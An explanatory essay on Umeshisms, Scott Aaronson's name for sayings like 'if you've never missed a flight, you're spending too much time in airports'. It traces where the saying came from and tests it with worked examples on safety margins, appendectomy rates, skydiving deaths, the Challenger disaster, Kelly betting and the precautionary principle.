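# Umeshisms: "If you've never missed a flight, you're spending too much time in airports"

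## What the saying means and where it came from

"If you've never missed a flight, you're spending too much time in airports" is an Umeshism, a saying that a person who has never suffered some failure is doing too much to avoid it. Scott Aaronson (2005), who works on the theory of quantum computing, named the pattern in *Umeshisms*, a post published on his blog that December. The name comes from Umesh Vazirani, the computer scientist who supervised Aaronson's doctorate at Berkeley and liked to repeat the airport sentence to students, friends and colleagues.

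The post is partly a joke about travel. Aaronson once dropped Vazirani off at 8 p.m. for an 8:30 international flight. He remembered the saying on a trip to Australia, when he nearly missed his plane at Heathrow and then missed a connection in Sydney after an hour in customs, where his luggage was searched for contraband fruit. But he also took the saying as a philosophy of life, which he summed up as "concentrate on the high-order bits."

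Computers store numbers as strings of binary digits, or bits, and the bits on the left count for more than those on the right. The string 10010110 stands for 150, and changing its last bit gives 151, while changing its first gives 22. The bits on the left are called high-order bits, and Aaronson uses the term for the few things that matter most. His examples of people who fail to focus on them are a squash player who runs for every shot, a student who is never late with an assignment, and a researcher who obsessively pursues an unimportant problem.

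Aaronson also points out that a successful strategy will sometimes fail, and he compares it to a randomized algorithm, a procedure that makes some of its choices by chance. The Miller–Rabin test, the usual way to check whether a large number is prime, picks a random number and uses it in a calculation that the large number either passes or fails. A prime always passes, and a number that is not prime passes at most one time in four. Ten rounds with fresh random numbers bring the chance of a wrong answer below one in a million. Mathematicians have known since 2002 of an efficient method that never errs, but it is much slower in practice, so cryptographic software still uses the fallible test. The comparison makes the traveler's risk seem a little easier to control than it is, because someone leaving for the airport has to guess at the traffic, while a programmer knows the error rate and can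 lower it by adding rounds.

There are two pieces of advice here, and one can apply without the other. The researcher with the unimportant problem has chosen the wrong goal, and failing more often would not help. The squash player has the right goal, winning the match, but puts too much effort into single points. Strictly, an Umeshism describes only the squash player's mistake. The remedy is to let some avoidable bad things happen, because preventing all of them would take more time and effort than the harm justifies. Ordinary advice about priorities does not go that far, since someone whose priorities are in order may still rank catching a particular flight near the top.

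Aaronson offered four more sayings on the same pattern. "If you never cut yourself while shaving, you're not shaving close enough" is the mildest, because a nick heals in a day or two. "If you've never been robbed, you're spending too much time locking doors" is less convincing, because turning a key takes a second and a burglary can leave people uneasy in their own home for years. Aaronson thought the third, "If you've never been rejected, you're not asking enough," was the easiest to state and the hardest to practice. The last was that a blogger with no regrets must be boring.

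### The contest

Aaronson then invited readers to do better by submitting up to three Umeshisms each by the end of December 28. The winner could ask him any question, and he would answer it on the blog. In *The winner*, Aaronson (2005) counted 35 submissions, 23 of which were eligible because they carried a name and met the deadline. He gave the prize to Peter Brooke for "If you've never had children, then you're spending too much time using protection." Brooke asked what else one could reasonably conclude, assuming God exists.

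When Aaronson announced the result, he noted that many of the entrants were making fun of the form. Some chose a failure that nobody would accept for the sake of efficiency, such as hitting the ground while skydiving. Others chose misconduct, saying that a president who has never faced impeachment hearings has not broken enough laws, or that a film fan who has never been fined $250,000 is paying too much for DVDs. Mohammad Mahdian applied the form to the contest, suggesting that whoever won had probably spent too long thinking of a good Umeshism. One entrant used a simple letter-substitution cipher to warn that anyone able to read the message was spending too much time on it.

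Readers objected to Umeshisms from the first week, and several of the objections were serious. On December 20 a commenter on Aaronson's post argued that arriving early removes the worry about catching the plane and leaves time to think about problems and watch people, while missing a flight can mean a night in the terminal and a large bill. Three days later another reader, who had just stood in the wrong line for 20 minutes and then learned that there were no seats for five days, proposed the reverse: "If you've ever missed a flight, you're spending too much time in airports." The point is fair, because if the goal is to spend fewer hours in airports, missing a flight works against it just as arriving early does.

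Other readers asked how to tell which bits are high-order. One pointed out that Aaronson had earlier recommended less research and more smelling of roses, and wondered whether that contradicted the new advice, given how much of their personal lives people like Einstein had sacrificed for their work. The reply, posted within minutes, was that smelling the roses might be a higher-order bit. That is a good reply, but it implies that the slogan doesn't help anyone rank the roses against the research. A late comment, from October 2006, went further, arguing that people often can't tell in advance which bit will turn out to be important.

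The comments also contain the first attempt to put the idea in terms of probability. Ari, who had submitted the skydiving line, suggested that people who try too hard to make a bad outcome less likely also shrink their good outcomes, and can end up worse off on average. Ari connected this with Nassim Taleb's *Fooled by Randomness*, a book about luck in financial markets, which Ari summarized as saying that investors will accept a lower average return for a steady record of wins, and that a fund that beats the market with high probability is setting itself up for an enormous crash.

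Bill Gasarch, a complexity theorist, contributed two Umeshisms about academic work. One is that researchers who have never had an article rejected are polishing too much and thinking too little. The other is that people who have never produced an incorrect proof are either not very creative or not reading their own proofs carefully enough. The last possibility matters because a record without errors may only mean that nobody checked for them.

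Gasarch described "the tyranny of the doable." There are always jobs that a person needs to do and knows how to do, such as proofreading or tidying files, and they can fill the day that should have gone to something hard. His example of something hard was P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. This differs somewhat from Aaronson's low-order bits. People choose proofreading because it is certain to succeed, while an hour on P versus NP is almost certain to produce nothing. Someone who picks tasks this way will have a long run of successes without being careful in the ordinary sense.

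### Who said it first

Vazirani was probably not the first to make the remark about airports. One anonymous commenter on Aaronson's post reported having heard it from the cryptographer Silvio Micali "a long time ago," and another remembered people attributing it to Micali in the 1980s. Aaronson replied that a quick search suggested it probably didn't originate with Micali either, just as the line about the shoulders of giants didn't originate with Newton. Micali and Vazirani had the same doctoral adviser at Berkeley, Manuel Blum, so the saying may have spread among computer scientists who knew each other, but no written evidence confirms this.

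The saying is better documented among economists. Barry Popik collected printed uses of it in *If you've never missed a plane*. The best comes from Jacob Frenkel, then governor of the Bank of Israel, in remarks to a panel on financial crises, published in a conference volume edited by Isard, Razin and Rose (1999). Frenkel recalled that Robert Lucas, a Nobel laureate and former colleague at the University of Chicago, once asked him how many times he had missed a plane. When Frenkel said never, Lucas told him that he must be wasting a lot of time at airports. Lucas then asked about speeding tickets, got the same answer, and concluded that Frenkel must be driving systematically below the limit.

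Frenkel used the story to argue to the panel that a country which avoids every financial crisis, whatever the sacrifice, is overdoing it. He added that anyone ready to miss a plane once or twice should also know what to do when it happens. Aaronson's post doesn't make this second point, which is sensible because the harm from a failure depends a good deal on whether there is a plan for it.

Two more uses that Popik found seem to be older than Aaronson's post, and neither mentions Vazirani. Participants in an internet newsgroup about the year-2000 computer bug quoted "Tate's Law of Airports," along with a corollary for people stockpiling supplies, that anyone who hasn't missed a meal in a while is storing too much food. They were still arguing about whether the bug would cause serious problems, so the posts presumably date from before January 2000. In July 2002 the economist Brad DeLong wrote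 on his website that the International Monetary Fund had such a good record of collecting its loans that it could not be optimizing. He compared this to his own dash to the airport, which he could not be optimizing because he had never missed a plane. DeLong wanted the Fund to lend more, for longer and with fewer conditions.

The saying is now most often attributed to the economist George Stigler, another Chicago laureate, but the evidence is thin. *The New Zealand Herald* reported in September 2013 that Stigler "is said to have once observed" it. In June 2014, Smithsonian magazine's *If You've Never Missed a Flight, You're Probably Wasting Your Time* said he "famously touted the idea," then discussed the mathematician Jordan Ellenberg, whose book *How Not to Be Wrong* (2014) works out the arithmetic of when to leave for the airport. Neither publication cited anything Stigler wrote, and both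 appeared more than 20 years after his death in 1991. The evidence for Robert Hall of Stanford is no stronger. Tyler Cowen's *Discover Your Inner Economist* has Hall saying "something like" it. Popik also lists Joseph Stiglitz as a candidate, but this looks like a slip, since the quotations he gives name Stigler.

Frenkel's account is the earliest dated attribution in print, and Frenkel heard the remark from Lucas himself, so the evidence for Lucas is much stronger than the evidence for Stigler or Hall. But the account doesn't show where Lucas got the saying, so it isn't enough to support Popik's conclusion that it appears to have originated with him. Stigler and Lucas taught at the same university for years, and either could have picked it up from the other or from someone nobody has thought to credit. By 2013 people could repeat the saying without crediting anyone. Larry Summers, the former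 US Treasury secretary, passed it on to David Kaplan (2013) in *The Fortune Interview* as an economist's tip for air travel, and added that he does miss a flight from time to time.

### The saying among rationalists

The economists used the saying, but the word "Umeshism" spread among rationalists, a loose community that grew up around the web forum LessWrong and has a large presence in Berkeley. Rationalists try to find and correct predictable mistakes in their own reasoning. Aaronson's examples suited them because a dislike of small, visible failures is one such mistake. People remember the sting of a refusal, but they don't notice the raise they missed by never asking.

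On LessWrong, the thread *What are some Meta-Umeshsims?* opened with Vazirani's sentence and Aaronson's four variants, and asked readers for other short principles that carry over easily to new situations. The Umeshism had become a template that people could fill in with their own habits. In practice, the advice is mostly to ask for more, send work out sooner and polish it less. Some people practice asking for more through rejection therapy, deliberately making requests that others are likely to refuse, until refusal stops frightening them.

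*UmeshFest* (Aaronson, 2024) describes how widely the word had spread. The May 10 post reports on a workshop at Berkeley's Simons Institute for Vazirani's 64th birthday, which the organizers subtitled "Don't Miss This Flight." Aaronson found that the computer scientists there used "Umeshisms" as a standard term. He also recalled telling his hosts at a dinner in a Berkeley rationalist group house that he had to leave to see his former adviser, Umesh Vazirani. They asked, "You mean *the* Umesh?!" and quoted the line about the missed flight.

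In *Spending Too Much Time At Airports* (2025), the widely read rationalist blogger Zvi Mowshowitz disputes the original example. He argues that unless people are extremely pressed for time, they should miss essentially no flights, because anyone with a laptop and a book loses little by waiting at the gate, and a bigger buffer makes the trip more relaxing. But he also thinks that travelers who aim to arrive two hours ahead are, with some exceptions, almost certainly making a mistake, because one hour is already very safe at American airports. On this view, people can be spending too much time in airports and still be able to cut back without missing flights, because the second hour adds almost no protection.

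## Why the best policy sometimes fails, and what a clean record proves

The argument for the saying has three premises. Setting out early takes time on every trip, including the many on which nothing goes wrong. Each extra minute of safety margin also buys less protection than the one before it, since the first few cover common delays, like a red light or a line at the ticket machine, while the fortieth helps only when something unusual has happened. Finally, missing a departure does limited harm, so a traveler can weigh it against time spent waiting. A sensible traveler therefore adds minutes only as long as the extra protection is worth the extra wait. Some risk remains at that point, so anyone who travels enough will eventually miss a departure without having made a mistake.

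In *Why we should err in both directions* (2014), the mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt illustrates this with invented but reasonable numbers. He supposes that missing a train is as bad as waiting 100 minutes at the station, and assigns a chance of missing it to each margin from 1 to 15 minutes. The expected loss from a trip, in minutes, is then the margin plus 100 times the chance of missing the train.

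| Safety margin (minutes) | Chance of missing the train | Expected cost (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 51 |
| 3 | 15% | 18 |
| 5 | 5% | 10 |
| 6 | 3% | 9 |
| 7 | 2% | 9 |
| 8 | 1.5% | 9.5 |
| 10 | 0.8% | 10.8 |
| 15 | 0.1% | 15.1 |

Allowing a sixth minute cuts the chance of a miss by two percentage points, which is worth two minutes of waiting. The seventh cuts it by one point, which is worth one minute, and the eighth is worth only half a minute. So the best traveler allows 6 or 7 minutes and misses 2–3% of trains. Someone who allows 15 minutes instead of 7 will wait an extra 400 minutes over 50 trips to avoid about one missed train, which by assumption is only as bad as waiting 100 minutes.

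Allowing too little time is a worse mistake than allowing too much, though. Allowing eight minutes too many loses the traveler about six minutes per trip, while allowing four too few loses nine. A traveler who doesn't know the true chances should lean toward leaving early.

The same arithmetic works for flights. Smithsonian magazine gave an example from Ellenberg's book in which missing a flight is as bad as losing six hours. A traveler who arrives two hours ahead misses 2% of flights, and the chance rises to 5% at an hour and a half and 15% at one hour. Including the wait, the expected losses are 2.12, 1.8 and 1.9 hours, so arriving an hour and a half ahead is best. But if missing the flight meant losing more than about 17 hours, as it might when the next free seat is two days away, arriving two hours ahead would be the best of the three.

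### Erring in both directions

Cotton-Barratt generalizes this into a principle he calls erring in both directions. When a choice lies along a spectrum, people should pick a point that might be too much and might also be too little. A traveler who is sure of having allowed enough time before a flight should allow less.

A graph of how good each margin is rises to a peak and then falls. The traveler's best guess is that the peak is at ten minutes, but it may well be lower and is very unlikely to be higher. If the peak is lower, trimming the margin to nine is an improvement. If the peak is at ten, trimming makes almost no difference, because a smooth curve is nearly flat at the top. It does real harm only in the unlikely case that the peak is higher. So nine is a better choice than ten, and the same reasoning supports further trims until the expected gain no longer exceeds the expected loss.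 By then there is a real chance that the margin is too small.

This argument assumes that the curve is smooth, as Cotton-Barratt points out. Suppose a ferry always leaves exactly on time and the walk to the dock always takes the same time. Any extra margin is wasted, but arriving one second late means missing the boat. The curve then peaks right beside a sharp drop, where cutting the margin slightly can be disastrous, and a traveler who knows the timetable never needs to miss a ferry. The curve may also have several peaks. The argument still works near the highest one, but it doesn't show which peak that is.

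The principle fails when the best amount of something is none. Nobody thinks that people who don't fear jail are committing too few armed robberies. The best number is probably zero, because even the first robbery does more harm than good.

The principle can also fail when there are only a few choices. Cotton-Barratt imagines a shop with bike locks at £5, £20 and £50. A buyer who is sure the cheapest is too weak but can't decide between the other two may reasonably take the £20 lock. That lock might be too weak, but it is almost certainly not stronger than the buyer needs, and no lock in the shop carries both risks. One reader said that a shop could exploit the principle by stocking an absurdly expensive lock to make the one below it look like a sensible compromise. The reply was that when there is a full range of options, the best choice will have some chance of error on each side, but so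 will many bad choices.

### The evidence in a clean record

So far the reasoning has gone from a good policy to occasional failures. An Umeshism goes the other way, from a lack of failures to a bad policy, which is a much weaker inference. It appeals to people because they can count missed trains more easily than they can judge their own caution. Cotton-Barratt says that bridge players, who can double the stakes on a hand, aren't doubling enough if they never lose a hand they have doubled. He would say much the same of someone who has made lots of grants without ever backing a project that failed.

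Suppose two people have each taken 50 trips. One allows 7 minutes and misses 2% of trains, and the other allows 15 and misses 0.1%. The chance of catching all 50 trains is 0.98^50, or 36%, for the first traveler and 0.999^50, or 95%, for the second. A clean record therefore favors over-caution by only about 2.6 to 1.

How much a clean record should change someone's mind depends on what they believed before. If a stranger was equally likely to be either traveler, a clean record raises the probability of over-caution from 50% to 72%. If only one traveler in four is over-cautious, the probability rises from 25% to 47%, and the stranger is still slightly more likely to have the margin right.

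Evidence from clean trips also builds up slowly. Ten clean trips favor over-caution by 1.2 to 1, and reaching 20 to 1 takes about 156 trips, which is more flights than many people take in a lifetime. Missing a train is far more informative. Over 50 trips, the traveler with the 7-minute margin has a 64% chance of missing at least one, compared with 5% for the traveler who allows 15 minutes. A record with at least one miss therefore favors the better policy by about 13 to 1.

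A clean record doesn't even rule out leaving too late. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains the "rule of three" that drug-safety specialists use for side effects that have not appeared in a trial. If none of n patients had the side effect, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for its true rate is about 3/n. By the same rule, someone with 50 trips and no misses could still have a true miss rate of about 6%, at least double the best rate in the train example.

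In *I've tracked my last 800 flights*, the statistician Nate Silver (2025) reports missing three or four of about 800 flights, or roughly 0.5%, and generally agrees with the saying. Yet someone with his habits would have a 61% chance of missing none of 100 flights. Silver blames all but one of his misses on misjudging the trip to the airport, and none on allowing too little time once he was there. A traveler can't tell from a count of missed flights whether to allow less time for the trip or less time at the airport.

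A clean record from calmer years can also be a poor guide when conditions change. In March 2026 a US government shutdown left airport checkpoints short of staff, and security lines in Houston reached four hours. Seewer (2026), in *‘Airport Dad’ faces reckoning amid long lines*, reported that one passenger arrived at the Baltimore-Washington airport more than three hours early and still missed her flight by ten minutes.

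### Objections to the argument

Time at the gate isn't always wasted, as Zvi and others have objected. Lance Fortnow, a complexity theorist who shares a blog with Gasarch, wrote in *Quotes with which I disagree* (2015) that he goes to the airport far in advance and works there, away from office distractions. Silver similarly adds 20 minutes for people who love airports.

This objection changes the numbers but not the method. If a minute at the station is only a tenth as bad as Cotton-Barratt assumed, missing the train is as bad as 1,000 minutes of waiting. The best margin is then at least 12 minutes, and the best chance of missing the train is 0.4% or less. The same figures would apply to someone travelling to a job interview, for whom waiting is as bad as Cotton-Barratt assumed but missing the train is ten times worse.

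A commenter on Fortnow's post replied that such considerations can lower the optimal chance of missing a flight but can't make it zero, unless a miss is infinitely bad or the traveler would rather be at the airport than at home. That is right as long as arriving earlier always makes a miss a little less likely. But someone who misses one flight in 500 will more likely than not have a clean record after 300 flights. So for people who don't mind waiting, the commenter's position is hard to distinguish from Zvi's view that they should miss essentially no flights, and their clean records are no sign of a mistake.

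Fortnow also called missing a flight selfish, because someone is usually waiting at the other end. He has seen people miss doctoral defenses because they didn't allow an extra half hour. The loss from a miss should include the harm to other people. If a late examiner wastes two hours for each of four people, the loss rises from 100 minutes to 580, and the best margin for the train rises to 12 minutes. Arriving early can also hurt other people. During the 2026 shutdown, the airport in Columbus, Ohio, told passengers that 90 minutes was enough, because people who came hours ahead were making the lines longer at busy times. Seewer noted that early arrivals were causing some other passengers to reach their gates too late.

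A critic on LessWrong pointed out that the advice helps people who are too cautious and harms people who aren't, a problem that better accounting doesn't solve. The critic wanted evidence that typical readers overestimate the risks by enough for blanket advice to do good, but there isn't much. Silver cites a poll by the economist Bryan Caplan in which more than a quarter of respondents said they normally arrive at least 100 minutes ahead, but Silver calls the poll unscientific, and some of those respondents may have had children or luggage to deal with. Other travelers have the opposite problem. *Risky 'airport theory' has travelers cutting arrival time for flights* (McGreal, 2026) describes a social media trend of arriving late, often just 15 minutes before boarding.

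The critic suggested a weaker version, that people who work to avoid a misfortune and have never suffered it should consider whether they are sacrificing too much. This is less memorable than the original, but it is about as much as evidence of 2.6 to 1 can support.

### Surgeons and the normal appendix

In January 2006 a commenter on Aaronson's blog posted an Umeshism that surgeons use: "If you don't see a normal appendix sometimes, you aren't being suspicious enough." Mandell (2022), in *A clinical trial and another clinical practice bites the dust*, recalls hearing the same rule from medical school onward. Some patients without appendicitis had to go to the operating room so that surgeons wouldn't miss anyone who had it. An inflamed appendix can burst and cause a dangerous infection, but its early symptoms resemble milder conditions. A surgeon who waits for certainty will spare some patients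 a needless operation, but others will get worse.

The negative appendectomy rate is the share of removed appendixes that turn out to be healthy. Before scans became routine, surgeons often accepted a rate of around 15–25%, according to *Imaging in Acute Abdominal Emergencies* (2025). They assumed a lower rate would mean more burst appendixes.

Pappas, Gale and Ross (1989) questioned that assumption in *Appendicitis can be treated safely with a negative appendectomy rate of 10%*. They reviewed 970 consecutive patients at a community hospital where doctors kept difficult cases under close observation instead of operating at once. Surgeons there found no appendicitis in 10% of operations, half the 20% that the surgical literature supported. The appendix had burst in 23% of patients, below the 25% that others had feared would be exceeded, and it never burst during observation. So 20% seems to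 have been too high already for a hospital with the beds and staff to watch people closely.

Computed tomography (CT), which combines X-rays into cross-sectional images, brought a larger change. *Negative appendectomy rate in the era of CT* (2010) compared patients at a large American teaching hospital from 1990 to 2007. Over that period, the share of appendectomy patients who had a CT scan first rose from 1% to 97.5%, and the negative rate fell from 23.0% to 1.7%. Surgeons also performed fewer appendectomies, 119 a year instead of 217. Other parts of medicine improved over the same period, so CT may not explain the whole change. But the lower negative rate doesn't seem to have come at the expense of more burst appendixes. Roupakias, Kambouri and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Between Negative Appendectomy and Complicated Appendicitis*, cite a meta-analysis in which the negative rate fell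 from 21.5% to 10% after CT became common, with no significant change in the rate of bursting.

More recent figures mostly fit this pattern. Physician's Weekly described a study of 11,841 patients who had their appendixes out in 2016, nearly 94% of them after imaging. The negative rate was 4.5% overall and 1.4% when CT was the only scan and pointed to appendicitis. It was 1.1% (2 of 180) in *Clinical Scores and Machine Learning at Matched Variable Domains in Acute Appendicitis* (2026), which covers a hospital where every patient had a CT scan before surgery. The rate is much higher in Britain. Lau, Tee and colleagues found a rate of 18.4% among 320 patients at an English hospital trust in 2023–24, only 55% of whom had imaging first (*Evaluating the Negative Appendicectomy Rate*, 2025).

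The negative rate also varied with the type of scan. In *CT Versus Ultrasound in Young Women With Right Iliac Fossa Pain* (2026), it was 11.5% for women who had CT, 30.7% for those who had no imaging, and 51.9% for those who had only ultrasound. Doctors may have used ultrasound for more puzzling cases, and about two-thirds of the ultrasound scans were inconclusive, so ultrasound probably didn't make the surgeons worse at diagnosis. Comparisons between hospitals also need care, because pathologists don't all define a healthy appendix in the same way. In *Negative appendicectomy rate as a quality metric in the management of appendicitis* (2012), Mariadason, Wang and colleagues raised the rate for one group of patients from 9.2% to 15.8% just by changing the definition. That is a big difference, but smaller than the fall at the American teaching hospital.

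The surgeons' rule was reasonable given what they could find out. With only an examination and blood tests to go on, they had many doubtful cases and could avoid needless operations only by delaying necessary ones. A good scan settles many of those cases, so surgeons can make fewer mistakes of both kinds. Better information would also help the train traveler in Cotton-Barratt's example. If live departure times halved the chance of a miss at every margin, the best margin would fall to 5 or 6 minutes and the chance of a miss to between 1.5% and 2.5%, so the traveler would wait less and miss fewer trains.

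Lau and colleagues note that most surgeons now consider a negative rate below 10% acceptable, so the 20% that was once ordinary would now be a reason to look for better ways to diagnose patients. They also warn that a very low rate may mean surgeons are waiting too long, so the old rule still applies at a lower rate. The right rate may fall further if missing a case is less dangerous than surgeons believed. Mandell thinks they may have overestimated the danger, because in a large trial patients who took antibiotics did about as well over 30 days as those who had surgery, although nearly half of the antibiotic group eventually had the operation.

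Radiation from a CT scan slightly raises the risk of cancer. Roupakias and colleagues give an estimate that an abdominal scan of a one-year-old carries a 1 in 550 lifetime risk of fatal cancer. A hospital that almost never removes a healthy appendix may therefore be scanning too many people.

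## When failure is catastrophic or cannot be undone

Ari applied the saying to a skydiver who has never hit the ground, and a LessWrong reader applied it to a pedestrian who must be spending too much time looking both ways because no car has ever killed them. Both versions have the same form as the airport saying, so the form can't be what makes the airport saying sensible.

An Umeshism implies both that a good policy accepts some chance of failure and that anyone who follows such a policy will have failed by now. Both claims are usually true of catching trains, given enough trips, since the best traveler in Cotton-Barratt's example misses 2–3% of trains. Only the first is true of crossing roads. A pedestrian who refused any risk of being hit by a car could never cross, but the right amount of risk is so small that most people who take it will never be hit.

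### How the best risk changes with the stakes

A simple formula shows how much the two claims can differ. Suppose a safety margin of t minutes leaves a failure chance of e^(−kt), where e is about 2.718 and k measures how quickly extra time reduces the risk. If k is 0.5, each extra minute removes about 39% of the remaining risk. Count each minute as a loss of 1 and a failure as a loss of L, so that the expected loss per trip is t + Le^(−kt). As before, extra time is worth adding until the loss from adding it equals the expected loss it prevents, which happens when the chance of failure is 1/(kL).

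When k is 0.5 and L is 100, the optimal chance of failure is 2% and the optimal margin is about 8 minutes, much as in the train example. If the loss from a failure, L, is 1,000,000 instead, the optimal chance falls to two in a million and the optimal margin rises to 26 minutes. A traveler who allows 26 minutes has a 99.8% chance of making 1,000 trips without a failure, so it would be wrong to conclude from such a record that the margin was too big.

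The best margin grows much more slowly than the severity of the failure. If the failure becomes 10,000 times worse, the best margin only slightly more than triples. The formula assumes that extra care keeps removing the same share of the remaining risk, which is rarely true for long. For example, looking both ways a tenth time won't protect a pedestrian from a car that swerves onto the sidewalk. Some precautions aren't worth the trouble even when a failure would be fatal.

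A large group can have many failures even when nearly everyone in it has a clean record. If a million people each made 1,000 trips with the 26-minute margin, about 2,000 trips would fail, though nobody had chosen badly. Skydiving is a real example. The United States Parachute Association (USPA) estimates that its members made 3.47 million jumps in 2025, when 16 civilian skydivers died in the country. According to USPA's *How Safe is Skydiving?* (2026), that is 0.46 deaths per 100,000 jumps. At that rate, a skydiver has a 99.5% chance of surviving 1,000 jumps.

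Skydivers trade safety for time in free fall. USPA's *Skydiver's Information Manual* sets a minimum opening altitude of 2,500 feet for experienced jumpers, which a local safety adviser can lower to 2,000. At a typical falling speed of 120 miles an hour, those 500 feet last about three seconds. The lower limit may not affect the death rate much, because many accidents happen when a jumper makes a mistake while landing a parachute that works perfectly, and opening it earlier wouldn't prevent them.

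### What survivors can learn from surviving

People survive missing a train, so they can count the trains they have missed. But every living pedestrian has no fatal accidents on their record, including those who cross without looking, so that record can't show whether they are too careful.

Suppose that sensible pedestrians die on two in every million crossings, and over-cautious pedestrians on one in every ten million. After 1,000 crossings, 99.8% of the sensible group and 99.99% of the over-cautious group are still alive. Survival therefore favors over-caution by only 1.002 to 1, compared with 2.6 to 1 for 50 trips without a missed train. Survival is better evidence that a pedestrian isn't careless. If careless pedestrians died on one in every thousand crossings, only 37% of them would survive 1,000 crossings.

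Some philosophers and scientists doubt that survival is even this informative when the failure would kill everyone. Such a catastrophe would have left nobody to record it, so they argue that the historical record makes these events look rarer than they are. They call the histories that nobody could have observed the "anthropic shadow." In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), the philosopher Teruji Thomas argues that this bias doesn't exist.

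In the comments on a forum post by Rose (2024), also titled *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, Trammell defended Thomas with an example. Suppose the yearly chance that a supervolcano ends all life is either 1 in 2 or 1 in 10, and both seem equally likely at first. After one year of survival, the probability of the higher figure falls from 50% to 36%. A year without rain would have the same effect on someone unsure about the chance of rain. Another commenter, Lukas Finnveden, replied that if there are two inhabited planets, one disputed rule for reasoning about which observer one is gives 38.5% instead. Both results are well below 50%, so survival is evidence of safety either way, but it takes a very long run of survival to tell a tiny risk from an even smaller one.

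Near misses are more useful to learn from than fatal accidents because they are more common and people survive to report them. USPA members used their reserve parachutes about once in every 726 jumps in 2025, roughly 300 times for each death. At that rate, someone with 1,000 jumps has a 75% chance of having used the reserve at least once.

The managers of the space shuttle drew the wrong conclusion from near misses. The shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986, killing all seven people aboard, and the physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated. His *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* reports that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 among working engineers to 1 in 100,000 among managers. The managers' figure implied that NASA could launch every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. Before the accident, NASA had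 flown 24 missions without losing a shuttle. If the chance of loss was 1 in 100 per mission, that would happen 79% of the time, so the record favored the managers' estimate over the engineers' by less than 1.3 to 1.

The seals in the booster rockets were much better evidence. Hot gas had eroded some of these rubber rings on earlier flights, although the design didn't allow for any erosion. On one flight the damage went only a third as deep as the cut that made a ring fail in an experiment, and officials called this a safety factor of three. Feynman compared the seals to a new bridge in which a beam cracks a third of the way through under its expected load. The bridge is still standing, but it has no safety factor. Officials had treated flights with damaged seals as successes, when those flights were the best warning they had.

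### Ruin and the size of a bet

A failure that kills nobody can still prevent further attempts. Gamblers who lose everything can't place another bet, however good the odds. In *A New Interpretation of Information Rate* (Kelly, 1956), John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, worked out how much a gambler should stake. He imagined a gambler with a private wire that carries the results of baseball games while bookmakers are still taking bets. The wire is noisy, so some of the results the gambler receives are wrong.

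If the teams are evenly matched and the tips are right 75% of the time, the gambler is in effect playing double or nothing on a coin and calling it correctly three times out of four. These are the possible results of starting with $100 and playing five rounds:

| Correct calls | Chance | Staking everything | Staking half each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 23.7% | $3,200 | $759 |
| 4 | 39.6% | $0 | $253 |
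| 3 | 26.4% | $0 | $84 |
| 2 | 8.8% | $0 | $28 |
| 1 | 1.5% | $0 | $9 |
| 0 | 0.1% | $0 | $3 |
| Average | | $759 | $305 |

Staking everything multiplies the gambler's money by 7.6 on average, but leaves the gambler broke 76% of the time. The gambler has money left only in the 24% of cases in which every call is right, and those cases account for the entire average. With more rounds, the average keeps growing while the chance of having any money left shrinks toward zero.

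Kelly looked for the stake that makes a gambler's money grow fastest over a long run of bets. If the gambler stakes a fraction f of it each round and wins with probability q, each win multiplies the money by 1 + f and each loss by 1 − f. The long-run growth rate is then q log(1 + f) + (1 − q) log(1 − f), which is highest when f is 2q − 1. With a 75% chance of winning, that means staking half, and the money grows by about 14% a round. Staking 90% would shrink it by about 9% a round, even though every bet is favorable.

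Kelly betting still involves losses. The gambler who stakes half loses a quarter of all bets, and has less than $100 after five rounds more than a third of the time. This gambler would win twenty bets in a row only 0.3% of the time, so someone with that record may well be turning down good bets. An Umeshism is reasonable advice here about losing single bets, but it would be terrible advice about going broke.

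One serious objection to Kelly's rule is that someone who values every extra dollar as much as the last should care only about the average, and staking everything gives the higher average for any fixed number of rounds. Kelly anticipated this and replied that in a game without end, the gambler who uses his fraction will, with probability one, eventually get ahead of anyone who uses a different fixed fraction, and stay ahead. But that reply leaves out how far ahead each gambler is when they are winning. Kelly conceded that if the game stops after a set number of bets, the best choice depends on how the gambler compares being broke with having a fortune.

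Better replies depend on the gambler's circumstances. Few people value every dollar equally, because a thousand dollars matters more to someone who needs it for rent than to a millionaire. Bookmakers also can't pay unlimited winnings. A gambler who started with $100 and won 50 rounds in a row would be owed more than $100 quadrillion. If winnings are limited, staking everything every time does worse than Kelly betting even on average, provided the game is long enough. People who go broke can also lose things outside the game, such as their home. But a gambler who valued every dollar equally, had nothing else to lose and faced an opponent with unlimited funds would be right to ignore Kelly.

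Kelly's rule also depends on being able to reinvest winnings. In the paper's conclusion, Kelly imagines a gambler whose wife allows him to bet one dollar a week but not to bet what he wins. He should stake the whole dollar every time, because losing it doesn't reduce what he can bet the following week. Missing a flight is usually like losing the weekly dollar, because the traveler has a bad day but starts the next trip in much the same position as before.

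### Ruin for everyone

Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) apply the idea of ruin to whole societies in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*. They warn that a small risk can look reasonable each time someone takes it and still lead to ruin eventually. If each attempt carries the same 1 in 10,000 chance of ruin, the chance of having been ruined is 63% after 10,000 attempts and over 99% after 50,000. But repeated risks don't always make ruin inevitable. If people learned enough to halve the risk after every attempt, the total chance of ruin would never exceed 2 in 10,000.

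Taleb and colleagues then argue more strongly that harm which lasts forever is infinite, so no finite benefit can justify any chance of it. An infinite loss in the formula for the best margin would mean waiting at the curb forever. They avoid this by applying their principle only to harm that could spread through a whole system, such as human extinction. They point out that people don't cross the road blindfolded and that one pedestrian's death doesn't spread to everyone else. They would let governments weigh the costs and benefits of small-scale nuclear power, because its accidents are local and well studied. But they want severe limits on genetically modified crops, which can crossbreed with wild plants and can't easily be recalled.

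In *Nassim Taleb, The Precautionary Principle, and GMOs* (2014), the neurologist Steven Novella responded to an earlier draft. He agreed that people should have essentially no tolerance for risks to civilization, but thought the argument too absolute. He would go ahead with an experiment that had a one-in-a-trillion chance of creating a black hole that swallowed the Earth if it could give the world cheap, clean fusion power. He also doubted that modified crops could cause global ruin, since even invasive species, which he considers far riskier, damage ecosystems without destroying them. He added that feeding seven billion people without such crops also has risks.

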